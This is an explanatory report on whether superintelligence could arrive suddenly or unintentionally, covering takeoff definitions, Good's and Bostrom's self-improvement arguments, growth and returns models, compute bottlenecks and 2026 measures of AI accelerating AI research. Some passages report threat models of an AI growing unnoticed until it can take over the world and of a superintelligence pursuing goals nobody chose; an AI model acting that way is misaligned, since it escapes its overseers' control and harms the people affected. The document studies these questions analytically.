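# Would superintelligence arrive suddenly and by accident? The arguments and the charge of speculation

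## What "abrupt" and "by accident" mean here

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the 1950s, mostly to ask whether anyone could build it, how soon, and whether people could keep control of it. A narrower dispute is about how it would arrive. Some writers hold that it could follow human-level AI within a very short time, perhaps days, and some that it could come about without anyone having meant to build it. Critics reply that these claims are speculation and that no observation could count against them.

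The two claims often appear together because the familiar picture of a laboratory experiment that gets out of control overnight contains both. But either can be true without the other, and evidence for one does little to support the other. Both also depend on words that people use in several ways, so two writers can disagree about whether superintelligence would arrive "suddenly" while expecting the same course of events.

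### Superintelligence and takeoff

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most gifted people in nearly everything, from scientific discovery to good judgement and dealing with others. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify either. They manage things that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do many things badly. The scientific community, for example, cannot hold a conversation. If such groups counted, superintelligence would have arrived centuries ago. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and what hardware it would run on, so a network of computers could qualify.

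Other writers set the bar higher. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry about a stage at which AI is "smarter than humanity collectively", according to a review of their book (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The choice of bar affects every claim about speed, because a higher one takes longer to reach.

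Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it fast or slow by how long it takes, but they divide the durations differently. In Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. In a September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change 2005, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours. A three-year transition is therefore "soft" for Vinge and "moderate" for Bostrom, and many people who have to plan for it would call it fast.

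A takeoff also has no clear beginning or end. AI systems overtake people at some tasks long before others, so "roughly human-level" describes a period rather than a date. Vinge allowed that people might debate when a soft takeoff began and ended. That debate has started. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that "we are now in the singularity", while describing one continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point.

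Recursive self-improvement means AI doing part or all of the work of building better AI, which then does that work better. An intelligence explosion is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. It is one proposed cause of a fast takeoff, though people sometimes use the two terms interchangeably.

### A short history

The expectation of runaway progress is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 used the doubling rate of coal extraction as a guide to technology in general. Adams later applied the same law to thought, and expected "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Alan Turing, unlike Adams, was writing about thinking machines. According to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), Turing thought it probable in 1951 that machines,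 once they had begun to think, would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in 1959, when he described how a machine better than any human at designing machines could design still better ones. He named this an "intelligence explosion" in a longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later writers date to 1965. The paper opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

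In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that greater-than-human intelligence would probably appear between 2005 and 2030, and that existing ways of predicting the future would fail at that point. He thought the triggering event would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a smoother version, in which a long period of exponential growth leads to a singularity in the mid-2040s.

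Yudkowsky argued mainly that an AI able to rewrite its own code would improve in a way that nothing in the history of life or technology had. The economist Robin Hanson doubted it. Both had taken part, with Vinge, in an email discussion of the singularity in September 1998 (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), and in November and December 2008 they debated Yudkowsky's idea at length on a blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is the book version of that exchange. "Foom" was their word for a sudden rise in one AI's abilities. Hanson expected small improvements to accumulate across a whole economy of developers. He came to see locality, the question of whether the gains would be concentrated in one project or spread across everyone, as their deepest disagreement.

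Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a much wider public and expressed the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving further. The central idea of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is that companies grow AI systems rather than design them, so a superintelligence would end up pursuing goals nobody gave it. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time on how quickly advanced AI will appear and evolve, which is quite a change from the debate of 2008.

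### Three senses of "abrupt"

A takeoff can be abrupt in three senses. It can take little calendar time, or it can be a discontinuity, a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, however long the jump takes. It can also be too fast for institutions to respond.

An invented case shows how these can differ. Suppose that some measure of AI capability has doubled every six months for ten years and continues to do so, and that superintelligence requires a thousandfold gain over human-level AI on that measure. That is about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so the takeoff lasts five years. Progress stays on the earlier trend throughout, so there is no discontinuity, and extending the trend line would have predicted the takeoff in advance.

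If a legislature needs three years to get from a first hearing to a law in force, capability doubles six times in that period, and the law applies to systems 64 times as capable as the ones witnesses described at the hearing. In general, if the doubling time is *d* and the institution needs a time *R* to respond, capability grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) before the response takes effect. For a regulator with emergency powers that take one month to use, the factor is 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, and the same growth rate is manageable. Whether a technology is "too fast to respond to" therefore depends on both the technology and the institution, and either slower growth or a faster response can change it.

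A discontinuity can take years. A new method might let a field that has advanced slowly for decades make twenty years' worth of progress, at the old rate, in five. That would be far above trend, but five years is long enough for many governments to hold hearings, draft a law and start enforcing it.

The least intuitive combination is a takeoff that is over in weeks and still exactly on trend. It happens if the trend was already accelerating. Let the first doubling take twelve months, the second six, the third three, and so on, each half as long as the one before. The first five doublings take a little over 23 months. The next ten, the same thousandfold gain as before, take about 23 days. An observer who had grasped the pattern would have predicted all of it, although no legislature could have kept up. (Whether any real process behaves like this is another matter.)

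Much of the older vocabulary conflates how long a change takes with how much warning precedes it. Vinge's hard takeoff is short and also comes "without obvious precursors", like an avalanche or an earthquake. But a short event can also be predictable. A solar eclipse lasts minutes, and astronomers can date it centuries ahead. In the 2008 debate, Hanson's models, as Yudkowsky describes them, implied an economy that doubles every month instead of every sixteen years. That is abrupt in calendar time and surely too fast for most parliaments to keep up with, although people remember Hanson as the sceptic. He objected to the idea that a single project would leave everyone else behind.

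### Four senses of "by accident"

"Accident" is looser still. In one sense it means that **nobody aimed at the capability**, and superintelligence was a by-product of work on something else. Vinge thought this was already happening with better networks and interfaces, where most developers didn't recognise that their work was progress towards greater-than-human intelligence. He had in mind people and computers working as a unit, but the same could in principle happen with AI alone, if firms that wanted only better assistants or trading software ended up building superintelligence.

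It can also mean that **nobody foresaw that a given step would produce superintelligence**. The researchers may want superintelligence very much but not expect it from the experiment they are running. Vinge imagined them offering the excuse that all the earlier models had been catatonic and "We were just tweaking some parameters".

"By accident" can also mean that **nobody noticed that it had arrived**. At the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's fear as an AI that grows within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world, without ever being both visible and weak enough to destroy. Superintelligence could also go unnoticed without growing that fast, if a developer's tests didn't cover the relevant ability or nobody ran them until the system had been in use for some time.

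Finally, "by accident" can mean that **developers build the system on purpose but it acts on goals nobody chose**. This is Yudkowsky and Soares's main worry. As Kraus relates it, they compare this to the human taste for ice cream and Doritos, which evolution produced while selecting for survival and reproduction. Training that rewards an AI for being helpful could likewise leave it with a strange goal that becomes apparent only in new circumstances.

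Only the first three of these are about how superintelligence comes to exist. This report calls them "unintended arrival", meaning that superintelligence comes about without its developers having aimed at it, foreseen it or noticed it in time. Goals that nobody chose are a fault in the superintelligence itself. A laboratory could announce a superintelligence two years ahead, switch it on as scheduled, and then find that its goals were dreadful. That would be a catastrophe, and perhaps the most likely one, but the arrival would have been intended. Conversely, a superintelligence that nobody planned might be harmless.

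The three kinds of unintended arrival are also independent of one another. A team can aim at superintelligence for years and still be wrong about which training run will produce it. A team that was building something else can soon recognise what it has made. Someone who argues that arrival could be unintended therefore has to say which kind they mean, because each needs different evidence. The relevant evidence for a lack of aim is what companies are trying to build, for a lack of foresight it is how well they predict the results of their own work, and for a lack of notice it is how good their tests are.

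### The four combinations

Speed and intention together give four cases. In the table, "abrupt" means taking at most months of calendar time, and "unintended" covers all three kinds of unintended arrival.

| | Intended | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | A company sets its AI to redesign itself behind closed doors, with superintelligence as the stated target, and has it within weeks. | Researchers change a few settings in a routine experiment. Within days the system outperforms every human expert, and they are as surprised as anyone. |
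| **Gradual** | Several laboratories declare the goal, publish their progress every year and reach it after two decades, at about the time forecasters expected. | Thousands of teams improve assistants, search tools and networks, each for its own market. Twenty years on, the connected systems outthink any person, and historians cannot agree on the year it happened. |

Vinge described both accidental and intended hard takeoffs. One might be the side effect of "some random, innocent experiment", and another the climax of a military arms race in which the builders know what they are trying to make. The 2008 debate was mostly about the intended kind. Hanson opened one post with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to improve its tools in secret until it can "take over the world", and Yudkowsky wrote of people who wanted to design an intelligence capable of redesigning itself. So the best-known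 argument for a sudden superintelligence doesn't require an accident, at least in the sense of nobody trying to build one.

In 2026 that sense has become harder to apply to the leading developers. Kraus reports that some company executives plan openly for superintelligence, or at least for what one slogan calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found a company named Safe Superintelligence, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs the year after. If one of these organisations succeeds, the field will not have found the capability while looking for something else. That might still happen at a firm that isn't pursuing superintelligence, or in a team inside a large laboratory that had a more modest product in mind. For the laboratories that have declared the aim, only the timing of their success or their failure to notice it could be accidental.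 A step they thought was routine might produce superintelligence, or they might have it for some time before they realise.

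## The argument from self-improvement

The best-known reason to expect an abrupt arrival is that machines able to design better machines could take over the work of improving themselves. Good argued for this in a few sentences. In numbered steps, including one that Good did not write down, the argument is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
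2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. *(Unstated)* Those machines could design better ones in turn, and each step is at least as productive as the last.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but they lead to only one better machine. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, the successor designs one that is 25% more capable than itself, the next gain is 12.5%, and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the repetition is only implicit in Good's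 text. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably". They argue that even if AI could do all of AI research, an explosion might not follow, because ideas might get harder to find or some scarce input might slow the rest of the work.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers came close to stating step 4. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. As evidence, Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, but that this small difference was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone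 had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both replies seem right, and they leave step 4, at least in this form, with little support from history.

Step 4 also leaves out how long each round of improvement takes. A series of equal gains is an explosion if each round takes a day, but fairly ordinary industrial progress if each takes five years.

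### Bostrom's rate equation

Bostrom's version, as Thorstad sets it out, replaces the series of machines with a rate:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. When an AI does its own design work, its optimization power grows with its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to I, so intelligence grows exponentially, though possibly quite slowly.

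To get an explosion, Bostrom made the stronger assumption that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I². In his example, people have been doubling a system's capacity every 18 months. Once the system contributes to its own design, its capacity doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

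### The growth equation

Recent models generalise this by letting the rate depend on any power of capability:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is capability, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). Only p determines whether that rate rises or falls as A grows.

- **p below 1.** The growth rate falls as capability rises. Capability still increases without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 0 growth is a straight line, and at p = 1/2 it is quadratic.
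- **p equal to 1.** The growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of (ln 2)/k.
- **p above 1.** The growth rate rises with capability, and each doubling takes less time than the last. The solution is A(t) = A₀/(1 − t/t\*)^(1/(p−1)), where A₀ is the starting level and t\* = 1/((p−1)kA₀^(p−1)). At time t\* the curve has a vertical asymptote, which means that capability passes every finite level before then.

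In all three cases, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last, so the time needed for a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, is easy to calculate.

| Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a year | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 20 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years | 10 months |
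| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 5.8 months |
| 2.0 | half as long | 2 years | 2 months |

When p is near 1, the starting pace affects how long growth takes more than the exponent does. If p is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one month, the process achieves the thousandfold gain in 20 months. If p is 1.2 and the first doubling takes one year, the same gain takes almost six years, although only this second process would reach infinity in finite time. Whether there will be an intelligence explosion is therefore a separate question from whether progress will be fast.

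Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects a real quantity to reach infinity. The claim is that the curve fits for a while before limits take over. Such curves can fit well and then fail. Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that extended the hyperbolic growth of world population to infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

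### Where the exponent comes from

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives p a meaning:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.6, the same researchers achieve only 0.66 times their old percentage growth rate once A has doubled. With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially, which Jones attributes to exponential growth in the population and, with it, the supply of researchers.

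AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is then L = CA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β.

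Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, so that p is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the doubled AI workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.74 and the added difficulty of finding ideas multiplies it by 0.66, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If λ stays the same but ideas get harder to find more quickly, with β at 1.0, then p is 0.8. The workforce still multiplies the growth rate by 1.74, but the added difficulty now halves it, so the growth rate falls by 13%.

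In this derivation, A no longer means intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion, since what multiplies is the number of AI workers. It could still serve as a lower bound, because the AI workers could also make themselves more intelligent. But the model treats the quantity of workers as a perfect substitute for their quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates the problem with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds that implausible, and most people who have run a research group would probably agree.

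### What the returns appear to be

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, so Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses the ratio between λ and β, called the returns parameter. This is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency, or makes an equivalent gain in capability, when cumulative research effort doubles.

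The returns parameter can be derived from Jones's model, in which the growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β. For that rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow in proportion to A^β, so each doubling of research effort goes with λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns parameter. It exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also when p exceeds 1, but the two numbers otherwise differ. In the accelerating case above, p is 1.2 and the returns parameter is 1.33.

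Forethought illustrates the threshold with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, which doubles the number of copies the hardware can run. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and so on, and the total time converges on eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

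For real software, Forethought relies mainly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared efficiency gains with growth in the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate of the returns parameter is 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures don't fully capture improvements made after the main training run or new capabilities, so Forethought adjusts upwards to roughly 1 to 4. It then lowers this to roughly 0.5 to 2 for the case where computing hardware stops growing, because some past software progress probably depended on having more hardware for experiments. Each adjustment is a judgement that changes the estimate by about a factor of two, which is more than the distance between the central estimate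 and the threshold.

Later estimates aren't far from 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and reports that the central estimates in earlier studies all lie between 0.8 and 4. Tadepalli also adds a second condition, meant to deal with the Radford problem. As well as needing less compute to run, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, fast enough that the shrinking human share doesn't hold back progress. Without efficiency gains, automating more tasks only spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly. The estimated returns on capability are 3.45, well above 1 but with a wide interval, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations.

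Both conditions hold in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is the share of draws from ranges chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. It does show that the published estimates leave the question largely open. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published figures for that rate differ by a factor of ten.

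Cunningham and colleagues instead model the loop as a chain of three responses: how much better algorithms raise capability, how much capability raises research effort, and how much effort improves algorithms. Growth accelerates by itself if the product of these responses exceeds 1. By their rough calibration, this would require each extra point on an index of AI capability to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from speed-ups reported by AI engineers that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and is rising. Ord adds that no measurement over a limited range could confirm an explosion.

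Because returns are so close to the threshold, the starting pace matters, and here Forethought's case is stronger. The computing power that trains a leading AI system could then run, on the 2025 estimate, hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Once such systems can do all of AI research, the research workforce would grow enormously in one step, and Forethought guesses that the doubling time for software would drop from about six months to one or two. If it drops to one month and the returns parameter is 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. With a returns parameter of 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

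### Diminishing returns

Thorstad's main objection to step 4 is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are used up. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and in the 2000s fewer than one. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields slowed. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the discoveries that remain rather than from the researchers, so replacing humans with machines would not remove it. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a mild decline in research productivity would compound into a large one.

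All of this is probably true, but Jones's equation already accounts for it, including the compounding, through the term β. The examples show that β is greater than zero, but growth slows only if β is greater than λ.

Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts on a chip about every two years, shows how far apart those two claims are. Thorstad cites a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping up the pace took about eighteen times the effort. But over those 43 years transistor counts doubled more than 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of effort, in a field that economists cite as a prime example of ideas getting harder to find. Forethought gives similar returns for hardware, about 7 historically and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022,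 and cautions that both may be somewhat too high.

The same figures bear on Bostrom's assumption about recalcitrance, which he defined as effort per unit of improvement. He assumed that capacity had doubled steadily under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad correctly objects that effort was far from constant, but his conclusion that recalcitrance increased doesn't follow. Capacity grew about three-millionfold while effort grew eighteenfold, so effort per unit of improvement fell enormously, even though effort per doubling rose. Correcting for that rise lowers the exponent in Bostrom's model from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives explosive growth.

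Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. They rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance. If intelligence responds that weakly to its inputs, even explosive growth in efficiency might not increase it dramatically.

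Part of this depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength, as Ord explains, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. It is less clear that the same is true of weather forecasts. The efficiency models avoid the problem by counting AI researchers instead of measuring intelligence, but then they predict a very large number of researchers, not superintelligence. Predicting superintelligence requires the further premise that so much research labour would find a way to build it.

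Cunningham and colleagues say that premise could fail if AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without matching gains in work that is harder to check. In the premise's favour, Forethought argues that humans are unlikely to be near the upper limit of intelligence, since they are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. But it accepts that the returns parameter must fall to zero as software approaches the limit. Thorstad and the modellers mainly disagree about how far above human level that happens, and none of the historical examples comes from that range.

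### Bottlenecks and the supply of computing power

Another objection is that even if AI researchers were plentiful and productive, something else would run short. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but the last tenth not at all, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Thorstad uses this point, from work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that even one persistent bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion. The AI researcher François Chollet made a broader version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Chollet argued that self-improving systems, such as science, already exist, and that bottlenecks and diminishing returns have kept scientific progress roughly linear even though the resources for it have grown exponentially.

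Physical experiments could be a bottleneck on self-improvement. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. A more intelligent agent is more likely to pick a hypothesis worth testing, but each test takes the same time whichever agent runs it. An agent with perfect judgement needed about 9 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and about 900 when each took 100. This result depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. Luuk also accepts that this bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes improving AI software.

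Even digital research may have components that AI doesn't speed up. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that uses computation for two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. Progress accelerates at first, then stalls as the other process comes to use nearly all of the computation. They call this a growth spurt. It would look like the start of an explosion, and progress would resume if AI learned to improve the other process too.

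The most important bottleneck for a software-only explosion is computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add it to Jones's model by making research effort depend on both labour and compute. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

- If σ is above 1, labour can stand in for missing compute, and the condition for an explosion is the familiar one, λ greater than β.
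- If σ is exactly 1, the condition tightens to (1 − γ)λ greater than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.6, any γ of a quarter or more prevents the explosion.
- If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers could set one off, and Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

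A σ below 1 rules out unlimited acceleration, but it can still permit a large one. If labour and compute have equal weights and AI labour grows a millionfold while compute stays fixed, research effort doesn't quite double at σ = 0.5, but it rises almost ninetyfold at σ = 0.9. Fixed compute eventually limits research effort in both cases, though at σ = 0.9 the limit might come too late to matter.

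Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily labour and compute substitute for each other, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, so firms that could easily swap labour for compute should have shifted strongly towards compute. Using raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. But leading models also grew, so near-frontier experiments required more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

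The estimates rest on 27 yearly observations and on a rough assumption, taken from one report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always uses a third as much compute as training. They can't settle the question, but they show that the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Forethought gives several reasons to think that AI researchers could work around a shortage of compute. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. Better judgement would prevent wasted runs. Small experiments can also predict large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The frontier-experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model weakens the first reason. If software improvements make the largest models more powerful to the same degree, a given stock of chips can still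 run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. Extrapolating from small experiments changes the conditions only if the ability to do so keeps improving as AI improves. That is quite possible, but it is a more specific claim than the general expectation that clever systems will find a way around the shortage.

### How long each round takes

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain feeds back immediately. In reality, developers or their AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can have a vertical asymptote.

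Suppose each round of self-improvement takes some time and adds a finite amount to capability. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the times had no finite total, only finitely many rounds would fit into any finite period, and their gains would add up to a finite amount. The rounds therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do, because they sum to two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

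Capability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds of self-improvement get shorter, however large the gain in each round. If every round takes the same time, a system that adds the square of its capability in each round grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. In the continuous equation, the same rule (p = 2) gives infinity at a definite date. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, the gains can shrink from one round to the next and still add up to infinity in a finite time. So step 4 of Good's argument isn't strictly necessary, provided that the machines get faster as well as better.

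Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion of this kind in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the work that keeps it doubling. After one doubling, the AIs doing this work think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years, at which point speed would be infinite.

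Suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The first four doublings still happen on schedule and take 3.75 years. In Solomonoff's version, the infinitely many remaining doublings all fit into the next three months, but with this minimum only one does. Growth then settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold annually, and a further thousandfold gain takes two and a half years. This assumes that each round still only doubles the speed. If rounds became more productive but still took three months, growth could continue to accelerate, though the speed would never become infinite.

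The minimum time needed for each round of AI software improvement is uncertain. Training a leading model can take months. Forethought replies that developers could spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain to spend on a larger model. If each run were shorter than the last, the delay could eventually approach zero, though Ord thinks that very unlikely. Some improvement loops are already short. An AI may take only seconds to rewrite the software tools around itself, for example. But such loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and they would probably run out of improvements unless the model itself changed. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing the next generation of chip-making equipment takes decades.

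Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. Growth would begin at its human-driven exponential rate, speed up as automation shortens the rounds, and settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter. Later it would flatten as capability approaches some limit. Only the second phase would be faster than exponential.

This makes a literal singularity less likely, but Ord warns against taking much comfort from it. Suppose AI made research ten times faster but the curve of progress otherwise kept its shape. Each year would then bring a decade's worth of advances in AI at the old pace, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each.

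## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Most models of self-improvement start from the point when AI can do all of AI research, which has not yet happened. But by 2026 AI systems were doing a large part of the work inside the companies that build them, so researchers could look for the feedback loop in those companies instead of inferring it from chess programs and transistor counts.

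*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They judge that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. The measurements of 2026 therefore cover only how much faster AI already makes AI research and whether that speed-up leads to further speed-up.

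### Code, research speed and capability growth

The most quoted figures are about code. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that, according to a securities filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

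Code is only one ingredient of research, and nobody thinks that research at Anthropic goes 45 times faster. A large rise in code output can produce a modest rise in research speed (how quickly a laboratory tries ideas and finds out which work) and a still smaller rise in capability growth (how much better the models get).

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, worked out how much of the eightfold rise in code might carry over into research. (Others at METR disagree with the assumptions.) In the simplest version, a researcher's output is

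output = (code)^s × (everything else)^(1−s)

where s is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. If s is one half and AI helps with nothing except code, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The estimated gain in researchers' overall output depends little on whether extra code is useful without more thinking, writing and discussion to go with it. If code and other work were strong complements, researchers would spend less of their time coding. AI would then have to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to reach eightfold code output, and the hours freed for other work would raise overall output 2.75-fold. If code could easily replace other work, researchers would spend most of their day coding. An hourly speed-up of under five would then be enough to explain the eightfold figure, and overall output would rise 2.9-fold.

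All this assumes that people spend their time where it helps the research most, and that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. Kwa doubts both, because writing code with AI is fun and much of the result is barely useful. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the range was wide. After allowing for these problems, Kwa's best guess is that AI coding agents make an Anthropic researcher about 2.5 times as productive.

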